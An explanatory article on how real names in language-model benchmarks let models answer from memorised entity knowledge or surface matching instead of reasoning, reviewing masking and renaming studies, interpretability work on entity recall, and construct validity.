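# Real Names in Reasoning Benchmarks for Language Models

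## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and why names matter

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word by training on a very large amount of text, and can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers count the model's correct answers and publish the result as a measure of some ability, such as mathematics, reading or reasoning. Many of the questions name real people, football clubs, companies, genes or television characters, often because the question writers took their material from real articles, scripts or datasets. But a model that has learned a lot about the footballer Lionel Messi can sometimes answer a question about him without doing the reasoning the question was meant to test, and its score then overstates how well it reasons.

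### Accuracy, and the claim behind it

The usual score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A model that gets 160 of 200 questions right has an accuracy of 80%. If the same model gets only 120 right after someone edits the questions, its accuracy is 60%. The difference between the two percentages is 20 percentage points, but the model has also lost a quarter of its correct answers, so "a 20-point fall" and "a 25% fall" can describe the same result.

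A score is also an estimate, because the 200 questions stand in for all the questions of that kind that someone might have written. If they are a random sample, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.8 percentage points for a score of 80% on 200 questions. A gap of two or three points between two models may well be noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The US standards agency NIST has since used the results of 22 models on three common benchmarks to show how evaluators can put more precise error margins on a score, though a precise score can still measure the wrong thing.

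Benchmark makers ask readers to infer a general ability from a model's score on a specific task. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent a "phenomenon", the abstract ability of interest. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The task is to give short answers to the problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 92.0% on GSM8K. This score shows that GPT-4 was good at multi-step reasoning only if getting the problems right requires such reasoning.

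Psychologists call the soundness of that step construct validity, meaning the degree to which a score measures the ability that its users take it to measure. They developed the idea for things like personality traits, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers care less about how a system does on any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file a tax return or teach a child. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 18.5% of the benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning, and only 53.4% of all the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), tasks in invented languages were difficult for models with strong results on established tests, and the paper's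 preferred explanation is that at least some of the established tests lack construct validity.

"Reasoning" is hard to define. Bean and colleagues suggest that when people don't agree on a definition, a benchmark's makers can at least state what the ability excludes. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Most people would accept that, and it is enough to show why names matter.

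### One question, with names and without

Take a short passage and a question about it.

> Lionel Messi played for Barcelona from 2004 to 2021, for Paris Saint-Germain from 2021 to 2023, and for Inter Miami from 2023. Which club did Messi join after Barcelona?

The right answer is Paris Saint-Germain. The question tests a small piece of reasoning about time: finding the year the Barcelona spell ended, finding the spell that began that year, and giving the club. A neutral label can replace each name.

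> Player A played for Club B from 2004 to 2021, for Club C from 2021 to 2023, and for Club D from 2023. Which club did Player A join after Club B?

The right answer is now Club C. The reasoning about dates that leads to it is the same as before, but the other ways of reaching it have changed a good deal.

| Way to the right answer | With real names | With Player A and Clubs B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
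| Compare the dates in the passage | Works | Works |
| Remember Messi's career | Works, even if someone deletes the passage | Fails, unless the dates give away that Player A is Messi |
| Remember this very question and its answer | Works, if the question was in the training data | Probably fails, since the remembered answer is "Paris Saint-Germain" |
| Find the club from the question in the passage and take the next club | Works | Works |
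| Follow the alphabet | No help | Works, since C comes after B |
| Guess between the two clubs that the question does not mention | Right half the time | Right half the time |

Only comparing the dates uses the skill the question is meant to test. Every other row is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without that skill. The fourth row relies on a matching cue, which is a name or phrase that points to the answer because it recurs in the passage, the answer options or the labels. "Barcelona" is the cue in the original version, and masking does not remove it because "Club B" recurs in the same places. Careless labelling introduced the alphabet shortcut. If the writer assigned the letters at random and listed Inter Miami straight after Barcelona in the passage, the dates would still give the right answer, but the alphabet and the next club in the passage would not.

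Whether using memory counts as a shortcut depends on the claim that the score is meant to support. A football quiz with no passage tests whether a model remembers facts such as those of Messi's career. Questions about fiction fall somewhere in between. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) studies questions about characters from television, films and novels, such as who is speaking in a stretch of dialogue. A model can name the speaker by recalling the script word for word, which is not what such tests are meant to measure. But good human readers also bring background knowledge to a story, so Jiang and Ferraro want models to use memory selectively, fitting what they know to the scene at hand.

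A single correct answer is not enough to tell which row of the table produced it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted the gene PECAM1 from a biology dataset, then asked an AI agent (a model that can write and run code) which of several genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in that dataset. The correct answer was PECAM1. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks. The agent could have reached that answer from prior knowledge or by eliminating the other options, but not from the deleted PECAM1 measurements.

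Zhang and Li also give a short proof of a general version of the point. For any run of an agent on the original data, including every step it wrote down, one can construct two agents that behave identically in that run but differently once the data change. One follows the new data, and the other keeps its old answer. A grader who has only the original run sees the same material from both and must give them the same mark. So no grader can tell from one run on unaltered data whether the answer depended on the data.

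Altering the passage in the Messi question can show whether a model is using the passage or its memory. Suppose the passage puts Messi at Inter Miami from 2021 to 2023 and at Paris Saint-Germain from 2023. A model that compares the dates will answer Inter Miami, while a model that relies on its memory of his real career will answer Paris Saint-Germain. On the true passage, both gave the same answer. Removing the names is a milder alteration of this kind, since it removes a cue to remember without putting anything false in the passage.

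### Seeing the question and knowing the person

Two rows of the table involve memory, and discussions of benchmarks often treat them as the same thing. Contamination means that the test questions, their answers or close equivalents were in the model's training data. Kearns lists it among the main reasons benchmark scores are misleading, because a model can reach an unrealistic score by memorising questions it was trained on. Entity knowledge is what a model learned in training about a named person, team, company or thing, whether or not the test question was in its training data.

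If somebody wrote the Messi question yesterday and has shown it to no one, no model can have trained on it, so it is free of contamination. A model could still answer it from entity knowledge, because newspapers and encyclopaedias have recorded Messi's move to Paris many thousands of times. Conversely, a puzzle about an invented player at invented clubs may sit on a public website for years and end up in the training data of every large model. The puzzle is then contaminated, even though nobody has entity knowledge of the player.

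The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A quiz page with the question "Where did Messi go when he left Barcelona?" closely matches the test question, so the item is contaminated for a model trained on that page. A biography of Messi contains the same fact, but it seems wrong to call every biography a leaked exam. Bean and colleagues discuss both cases as contamination, warning that a score can lose its validity through direct exposure to the test items, memorised partial answers or closely related information. That is a fair warning about validity, but anyone who wants to repair a test needs to treat the two cases separately, because a fix for one may not fix the other.

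Keeping test data secret does not stop a model from using what it already knows about the names in a question. In July 2026, NIST started an evaluation programme that keeps its test data out of developers' reach. The agency's aim is to limit accidental leaks of test data into training data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. One of the programme's first subjects is genomics, and a model given a hidden question about a famous gene can still draw on everything biologists have published under that gene's name. Removing names makes such knowledge harder to use, but a model that has memorised a test item may still recall it from the remaining words.

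Benchmarks can partly avoid the problems of leaked questions and memorized facts by asking about new events. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Messi retired from international football in October 2026, so a model whose data ends before then cannot have learned of it from a leaked question or from the news. This works only until newer models are trained on later data.

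When a benchmark requires world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, Bean and colleagues recommend a more direct check, which is to test that knowledge separately and adjust the score. They are concerned with models that fail because they lack a fact, but the same check also catches models that succeed because they already know it. For example, if we remove the passage about Messi and ask the question again, any accuracy above guessing must come from something other than the passage.

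### An early attempt: the CNN/Daily Mail test

Name removal here means any change that takes real names out of a question. The practice is older than the current generation of models. Its forms include masking, which replaces each name with a consistent placeholder such as Player A, and name replacement, which consistently substitutes another plausible name. In Jiang and Ferraro's work on dialogue from a television comedy, masking changed Sheldon and Amy to P0 and P1, and one kind of replacement changed them to Andrew and Sally.

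The best-known early example of masking is a very large reading test built in 2015 by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They used articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, which came with short bullet-point summaries. They blanked out a person, place or other named entity in a bullet point, and the system had to fill the blank from the article. This gave them more than a million questions at almost no cost, but some could be answered without using the article. Given the headline "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", a program that has learned which words tend to occur together in the Daily Mail will fill in "cancer". So the researchers replaced every named entity with a code. In one article, for example, *Star Wars* became @entity6. Each entity kept the same code throughout an article, but the researchers reshuffled the codes for each question so that no code could acquire a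 meaning of its own.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, found the argument for the codes convincing, then read 100 of the CNN questions to see what the test measured with the codes in place. In 13 of them, the words around the blank appeared almost verbatim next to the right code in the article, and in another 41, a single sentence of the article paraphrased the question. Partial clues, such as a shared word or concept, were enough for 19 more. Only 2 required combining several sentences. The remaining 25 were nearly impossible to answer. In 8 of these, the software that decides which phrases refer to the same entity had made a damaging mistake, and the other 17 were so ambiguous or difficult that a human could not answer with confidence.

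Their own systems support this. A simple classifier using eight kinds of hand-made clue, such as how often a code appears in the article, answered 67.9% of the CNN questions correctly and beat every neural network in DeepMind's original paper. Removing the clue that looked for a direct match between the words next to the blank and the words next to a code lowered accuracy on the development questions from 67.1% to 60.5%, the largest drop for any clue. Masking kept systems from using much of what they might know about the people in the news, but they could still answer many questions by relying on matching cues.

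Replacing names with codes also causes information loss, because it removes something that a sound reasoner would need. Chen and colleagues remark that the codes make the task much harder for people, and sometimes impossible, because people use what they know about the world to make sense of an article. A low score on a masked test can therefore mean that the model had been relying on the names, or that masking made the question worse.

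*Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) explains that the makers of a later dataset called Who-did-What, unlike DeepMind, kept the real names of people as the answer choices. They took each passage from one news article and its question from another article about the same events. This makes word-for-word matching less useful, but a system can still use any information it has about the people.

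## How a name calls up memorised facts

A model can answer the Messi question from memory because his name gives it access to facts from its training. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, have partly worked out how this happens. Others have removed the name, or kept names out of the training text altogether, and measured how much a model can still recall.

### From the tokens of a name to a known person

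A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the list for "Messi" can include information from the "Lionel" before it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, units that each respond to some pattern in the list and add to its numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to predict the next token.

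Half a name is rarely enough to identify anyone. In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. The model has to connect both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball, but it has no reason to think that somebody called Michael Duncan plays it. A system that just adds up evidence from the two halves of a name cannot manage this. If *f* is the total evidence for basketball, then

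*f*(Michael Jordan) + *f*(Tim Duncan) = *f*(Michael Duncan) + *f*(Tim Jordan),

so high scores for the two real players force a high score for at least one of the mixed names. The layers therefore need to compute something closer to a logical AND. The team found that five early MLP layers were enough to pick the right one of three sports for 86% of the names in a filtered set. How those layers did it remained murky. One neuron responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, but different neurons mattered for different facts about Jordan, and the team considered that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the process.

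In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found a clearer pattern, at least in one model. They wrote varied prompts about 200 popular entities, including people and places, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they scored every neuron by the square of its average response divided by the standard deviation of its responses, which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. They call the top neuron for each entity its entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, 99% of these cells were in the first six of 28 layers.

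Multiplying the output of the Obama cell by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 cells. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same cell as the correct spelling. Variants of "FBI" also shared a cell, as did the names of Paris in different languages. This suggests that the cells respond to the entity more than to the spelling. But in the published list, Atlético de Madrid shares a cell with Madrid, and Helen of Troy shares one with Troy.

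In what amounts to a masking experiment, Yona and colleagues also replaced the name with X in questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?" They kept the 109 questions for which the model had ranked a right answer among its five most likely next tokens when it saw the name. With X in place of the name and a generic "average entity" signal at that position, the model ranked a right answer that high on only 1.8% of them. When the researchers also switched on the right entity cell, the figure rose to 63.3%, while switching on another entity's cell left it at 1.8%. The facts were still in the model, but masking the name had removed the usual way of reaching them. The 63.3% somewhat overstates the effect because the researchers chose the best signal strength for each entity. The evidence from other model families was also weaker and less consistent.

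### From the person to the answer

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarises fact recall in three steps, following 2023 work by Geva and colleagues. Early MLP layers add attributes of the named subject at the subject's position. Information about the relation in the question then travels to the final position, where attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's position. For the question "Which club did Messi join after Barcelona?", early layers would add facts about Messi's career at "Messi", information about joining a club after Barcelona would travel to the end of the question, and attention heads there would extract "Paris Saint-Germain".

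The enrichment seems to happen whether or not the question needs it. In the idealised account in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the model has an internal feature for Michael Jordan, a pattern of numbers that stands for him. Its connections to other features encode what the model has learned about him, so those facts become active whenever the Jordan feature does. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) fits this account. In the 28-layer network it analysed, attention heads that favoured recall were concentrated in the shallower layers and focused narrowly on entity tokens, while heads that favoured reasoning were deeper and attended more broadly. A model may therefore recall a person's career before it does most of the date comparison.

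A model's internal activity also differs between known and unknown names. In 2025 Ferrando and colleagues reported two features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one more active on known entities and the other on unknown ones. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names, with scores of 0.874 and 0.745 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the unknown-entity feature far beyond its normal range raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined from 33.0% to 79.0%. But setting it to a high value within its normal range changed that share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be noise. There is therefore little evidence that the model relies on either feature to decide whether to answer.

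Che and Li also compared questions that named the same thing in two ways, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's entire internal state at the end of the common name into the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the whole difference. Copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. So the advantage of a familiar name is already present in the model's internal state by the end of the name, but that feature alone does not account for it. Replacing a name with a rarer one for the same entity can therefore make facts about that entity harder to recall.

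### ShadowBench: the same facts without the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) measures this loss of access directly. Each question describes a person through one fact and asks which of four other facts is about the same person. For example, one question describes "the subject" as the founder of the space company Blue Origin, and the right option describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The model has to identify the person from the first fact and then connect that person to the second. The control version replaces "the subject" with the person's name. Neither version includes a passage, so the model has to rely on memory in both.

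The facts come from Wikipedia as of 1 January 2023 and concern people in technology, tennis players and actors. Maharjan and Liu manually checked that each description fit only one person. They ranked people within each field by page views, number of references and article length, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The upper tier is the top 10%, and the lower tier is the bottom 10% of those whose articles have at least 15 sentences. The table gives accuracy with the name and then without it, for three of the five models they tested.

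| People in the questions | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, well known | 74.45% → 62.0% | 97.59% → 92.48% | 98.76% → 96.13% |
| Technology, little known | 56.70% → 56.70% | 89.06% → 76.63% | 91.59% → 80.65% |
| Tennis, well known | 57.96% → 47.77% | 93.39% → 87.28% | 93.39% → 88.06% |
| Tennis, little known | 56.62% → 53.56% | 85.08% → 77.96% | 84.78% → 79.05% |
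| Actors, well known | 54.12% → 44.0% | 96.82% → 95.36% | 99.14% → 98.54% |
| Actors, little known | 40.29% → 41.0% | 77.56% → 56.93% | 78.42% → 61.69% |

Removing a person's name lowers small models' scores more when the person is famous, and large models' scores more when the person is obscure. Qwen3-8B lost 10 to 12 points on well-known people and almost nothing on little-known ones, and Llama-3-8B, another small model, showed the same pattern. These models had learned too little about obscure people for the name to help much. GPT-5.4 and Claude had learned a good deal about them but often could not identify them from a single fact, so on little-known actors GPT-5.4 lost 20.63 points and Claude lost 16.73. They could usually identify famous actors without the name, and lost 1.46 and 0.60 points.

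Maharjan and Liu call the name a "mandatory" trigger for recall about well-known people, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's 98.54% without it. Their headline figure, a fall of over 20% for frontier models, holds only for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, and only for little-known actors. The results do support the claim that a name is usually the easiest way to retrieve a fact, and that how hard the other ways are depends on how much the model has learned about the person.

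The models' written reasoning shows one of these alternative routes, which is to work out the missing name. Given the Blue Origin question, Qwen3-8B wrote that the founder was Jeff Bezos, noted that Bezos also founded Amazon, and picked the matching option. This was partly by design, since the instructions told models to guess which real-world entity the question described, and a worked example did so with Marie Curie. To test whether writing the name mattered, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation, because accuracy on these questions could only fall from 100% and they do not report a repeat run under the original instructions.

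The scores for Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. When it reasoned in writing before answering, its accuracy rose from 33% to 52% on well-known actors but fell from 38% to 31% on little-known ones. Accuracy also rose for well-known people and fell for little-known people in technology and tennis. Writing out a guess at the person's identity seems to help the model when it can guess correctly and mislead it when it can't.

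Removing the name was not enough to make the questions a fair test of this kind of recall. In the first version, models could match a "she" in the question to the only woman among the options, so Maharjan and Liu replaced pronouns with "the subject" as well. Models could still use dates to tell a pioneer of the 1950s from a chief executive of the 2020s, so the researchers restricted the wrong options to people within 25 years of the right one. Phrases such as "Best Actress" and "WTA", the women's professional tennis tour, still ruled out all the men. In the third version, every wrong option was about someone of the same gender as the right one. The dates and gendered phrases stayed in the text, but they no longer singled out the answer.

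Over the three versions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on well-known actors fell from 57% to 48% and then to 44%, as one would expect if it had been using these clues. Llama's accuracy on the same group rose from 36% to 52% and stayed there, so the changes did not make the test harder for both models. The descriptions also keep other real names, such as Blue Origin, from which a model can work out who the person is. This is called re-identification, and it is a problem for any test that removes names.

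ShadowBench's control tested recall of facts about known people, not reasoning. When the name was removed, a model had to work out who the person was before it could recall the fact, and the fall in accuracy measures the effect of that extra step. Removing names from another benchmark that relies on outside knowledge can lower accuracy for the same reason, even without contamination.

### When the passage leaves a gap

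Most reasoning benchmarks supply a passage, and a model may not use memorised facts if the passage contains the answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested this with the names of 995 public figures and three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the famous names. The models had to label each person's occupation, age bracket and country using only the text, and to choose "cannot determine" if the text did not give the answer.

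Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for instance by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model gave a remembered label for these texts, although the models recognised 92.7% to 98.8% of the names. Other texts left the facts out. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when the text mentioned only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Across all the celebrities, it gave the remembered occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. For invented names in the same texts, all three rates were zero. Claude and Gemini chose "cannot determine" every time.

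GPT-5.6 Luna would probably pass the check with the altered Messi passage, because it follows a passage that contradicts its memory. But it sometimes fills a gap from memory when the passage is incomplete, and the check would probably miss this. Checking the answers against an encyclopaedia would not reveal it either, because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity.

Wang and Song also paired a celebrity's first name with a different surname, and the surname with a different first name, but neither produced any unsupported labels. The effect therefore came from recognising a particular person, not from a general association with names like "Sheryl". This is consistent with models having to combine both halves of a name before they can recall anything about the person. Names one letter away from the celebrity's triggered the shortcut in only about 1% of cases, even though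 GPT-5.6 Luna could usually identify the celebrity that such a name resembled.

Recognition alone does not explain the results, since Claude and Gemini also recognised the celebrities but did not use memorised facts about them. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupations also depended on the instructions. It rose from 17.0% to 29.3% when Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific label, and to 25.7% when they warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. Masking the name reduced the rate to zero, but so did adding one sentence saying that the person in the text was not the famous namesake. Test-makers may therefore be able to prevent this particular shortcut without removing names.

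### Which names are famous to a model

Wikipedia page views, a common proxy for fame, did not predict GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour well. Wang and Song found no reliable difference in unsupported occupations between the most and least viewed thirds of the people they tested. However, all 995 were among the most viewed people on English Wikipedia, so even the bottom third was famous. How long the attention lasted mattered more. The effect was 30.7 points for people with sustained attention over the year, 18.0 for those with intermittent attention and 7.3 for those with a spike in a single month. A plausible reason is that models have more training text about people who stay in the news for years. The effect was also larger for musicians (26.5 points) and politicians (23.6) than for film and television personalities (13.9).

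*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) takes a more direct approach by testing the models themselves. It gives 36 models a name and a short description of the person's role, and counts how many supply a specific, correct fact that the description does not give away. The share that do is the person's NameRank. A NameRank of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models supplied such a fact, and 0.90 means that nearly all did. A benchmark-maker could use this score to sort questions by how much their names are likely to help, which page views can only approximate.

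### Models trained without names

If language models retrieve facts about people and places mainly through names, a model trained without names should learn few such facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on the original text, and the other on the same text with names replaced by labels such as PERSON184. The software that replaced the names left numbers and dates in place and missed an estimated 10 to 13% of names.

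As a baseline, the researchers then asked questions without any supporting passage, which is called closed-book testing. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text averaged 34.1% on two sets of factual questions, while its counterpart trained on text with names masked averaged 2.9%. Accuracy was 20.9% when the software masked half of the names it detected and 9.0% when it masked three quarters. Hiding random tokens at a matching rate lowered accuracy only to 28.7%, so most of the loss came from hiding names rather than from damaging the text in general.

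The closed-book scores are hard to interpret because Cohen and colleagues also masked the test questions, and no model can say where PERSON184 was born without a passage, whatever it learned in training. They list the same 2.9% for a version tested without masking, which would answer this objection, but they do not discuss that figure. On the tests with a passage, which are easier to interpret, the model trained on masked text averaged 48.1% across four sets of factual tasks, against 43.1% for the ordinary model, so it had lost its memorised facts about names but could still find answers in a text.

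Masking names later in training had a much smaller effect. Continuing an ordinary model's training on masked text lowered its closed-book accuracy only from 34.1% to 28.5%, so the model kept most of what it had already learned about names.

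## How a name lets a model match instead of reason

A model can use a name to find the right answer even when it knows nothing about the person. If the name in the question also appears in the passage, the model can copy whatever is next to it there. It can also match a word in the question to an answer option or a label. In ShadowBench, for example, models could match "she" to the only woman among the options. A model with web access may also search for the name, but matching requires only the question itself. Matching works as well for "Player A" as for "Messi", so masking alone does not prevent it.

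### Two versions of the Messi question

Suppose the passage mentions only one club besides Barcelona.

> Lionel Messi played for Barcelona from 2004 to 2021 and for Paris Saint-Germain from 2021 to 2023. Which club did Messi join after Barcelona?

The answer must be a club, and the question already contains "Barcelona", so the only club left to copy is Paris Saint-Germain. A model can answer correctly without using the dates or even the word "after". If "after" were changed to "before", a model that matches would still answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the passage doesn't contain the answer.

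A longer passage can bring in Luis Suárez, Messi's former teammate, so that there are four clubs and the dates overlap.

> Lionel Messi played for Barcelona from 2004 to 2021, for Paris Saint-Germain from 2021 to 2023, and for Inter Miami from 2023. Luis Suárez played for Barcelona from 2014 to 2020, for Atlético Madrid from 2020 to 2022, and for Inter Miami from 2024. Which club was Suárez playing for when Messi joined Paris Saint-Germain?

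The answer is Atlético Madrid. To work it out, a model has to find that Messi joined Paris Saint-Germain in 2021, then find which of Suárez's spells includes that year. Copying the first club after "Suárez" wrongly gives Barcelona, and copying a club next to "Paris Saint-Germain" wrongly gives Barcelona or Inter Miami. A random guess among Suárez's three clubs is right one time in three.

A model could still answer this version without reasoning, because Atlético Madrid is the only club that the passage mentions just once and the question leaves out. A test-maker could ask several questions about the same passage so that no single shortcut of this kind works for all of them. A model may also answer from its training data about where Suárez was in 2021, which masking would make harder.

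### Renamed answers in reading tests

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, trained three language models on five question sets. The models could answer only by selecting a stretch of the passage, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the stored one. The researchers then replaced the name in the answer, wherever it occurred, with a name from another answer in the same test set, a real name from a database, or a string of random letters. The table gives the results for one of the models, BERT.

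| Question set | Original names | Names from other answers | Names from a database | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| SearchQA | 69.5% | 53.6% | 50.2% | 23.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.4% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 25.4% |

The large falls are all in SearchQA and TriviaQA, probably because of how their makers built them. For the other three datasets, people marked the answer in a passage. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, software paired each question with web text that contained the answer, whether or not the text supported it. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such pairs has trouble learning to read for the answer and instead learns which names tend to be right. In their example, a model may pick the author Jack Higgins whenever the passage mentions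 him and the question asks for an author.

The different kinds of replacement name help separate the causes. A name from another answer breaks the link to what the model knows about the original person, but it is still a familiar kind of name. On TriviaQA, this lowered BERT's score by 14.4 points. Database names lowered it by a further 8.6 points and random letters by another 25.0, and Yan and colleagues attribute these extra losses to the strangeness of the names. With database names on TriviaQA, BERT lost 36.3 points on questions about places, 19.0 on people and 16.8 on organisations. The training set had only 12,000 place names, compared with 54,000 names of people, so BERT had probably had less training in treating an unfamiliar word as a place. Some of the fall may also come from faulty questions, since a manual check of 30 TriviaQA items about people found that the software had replaced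 the name correctly in only 86.7% of them.

When an answer in SQuAD is renamed, it stays in the same sentence, among the same words. A model that finds the sentence by matching those words to the question can copy the new name as easily as the old one. Yan and colleagues take the small drops on SQuAD as a sign that models learn to read when the passages contain proper evidence, but the test can't distinguish reading from this kind of matching.

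Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, made broader changes to SQuAD2.0, a later version that includes questions the passage does not answer. They substituted African names for six types of name, including those of people, cities and organisations, in the question and title as well as the passage. Scores again fell modestly, by 3.9 points for DeBERTa-large, 3.5 for RoBERTa-large and 1.5 for BERT-large.

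BERT's overall score fell only slightly because its score on answerable questions dropped from 79.4% to 71.5% while its score on unanswerable ones rose from 82.3% to 87.1%. Unfamiliar names seem to have made the model more likely to predict that a question had no answer, which is correct for half of the test.

Siro and Ajayi's results suggest that organisation names are at least as hard for BERT-large as people's names, which they single out as the hardest type. The model scored 80.8% on the original test and 79.3% when every name was changed. It scored 80.6% when only organisations kept their original names, and 80.1% when only people did. Many of the new organisations were small local ones that the model had probably never seen. The differences in score are too small to settle which type is harder.

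Some of the swaps also damaged the text. In one original sentence, the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. The software replaced these names with Aremu, Nairobi and Nigeria, and the new sentence no longer makes sense because the name Nairobi could not have come from Aremu. The swap removed information that a model cannot recover by reasoning.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

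Another way to stop matching is to keep the names and reword the question so that it shares no words with the sentence that answers it. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does this for tests of long texts. In the usual test, the maker hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a very long irrelevant text, and the question often repeats words from the needle. In NoLiMa, the needle might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Searching the text for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the opera house is there.

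GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 99.3% when the text was short and 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long. At that length, most other models scored less than half of what they had on short texts. Models did much better on long texts when Modarressi and colleagues put the shared words back, either by asking directly about the fact in the needle or by listing the right character's name among several options. The second change matters for anyone who writes multiple-choice tests, because the model still had to connect the opera house with Dresden, but the options gave it a name to look for. By contrast, adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword lowered scores further.

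Small models still score poorly on the test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, the same model fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The two tasks differ in more than shared words, so matching cannot explain the whole gap. Changing how the model handles the positions of words raised its NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, which suggests that the model often had the fact about the world stored but failed to locate the sentence.

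Misleading matches seem to be part of the difficulty. *UNREAL* (2026) reports an experiment that always gave the model the right piece of text and added irrelevant pieces. Irrelevant pieces that a retrieval system had chosen for the question lowered the NoLiMa score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as more were added.

NoLiMa removes the matching cue, but its questions depend on entity knowledge. If someone masked "Semper Opera House" as Building A, the question about Dresden would have no answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this by having models cite the sentences they rely on. Some versions also add a second needle that either agrees or conflicts with real-world knowledge. The conflicting version is the same kind of check as the altered Messi passage.

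Removing shared words doesn't remove every kind of matching, though. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) studied AI agents that keep a long-term store of facts about a user. Before looking anything up, the agent had to judge whether the store held an outdated record that would spoil its answer, such as a plan the user had cancelled. It saw only the number of records of each kind and a list of the records' names, such as "hiking_preference". These are names of stored attributes, so a model's knowledge of famous people doesn't help.

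Each of 148 questions came with three versions of a store, which differed in a single attribute. Mullick and Tüzün compared the models with a simple lookup, in which no language model did the judging. The lookup converted the question and the listed names into numbers representing their meanings and measured how close they were. Where the list named the outdated attribute, the lookup scored 0.92, against 0.5 for chance. The three strongest models scored 0.93 to 0.94, which was not reliably better than the lookup. The task was therefore mostly a matter of matching a question to a name, although it seems to require judgement.

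They then reworded 115 of the questions so that none shared a content word with any name in the list. A lookup based on shared words necessarily fell to 0.50, while the lookup based on meaning lost only 0.02. The two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, lost more than that, but one stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the lookup by 0.04 on one of the study's two measures. Mullick and Tüzün caution that the reworded questions are also vaguer, which makes them harder for any reader, so the smaller models' losses don't necessarily mean they had been relying on shared words.

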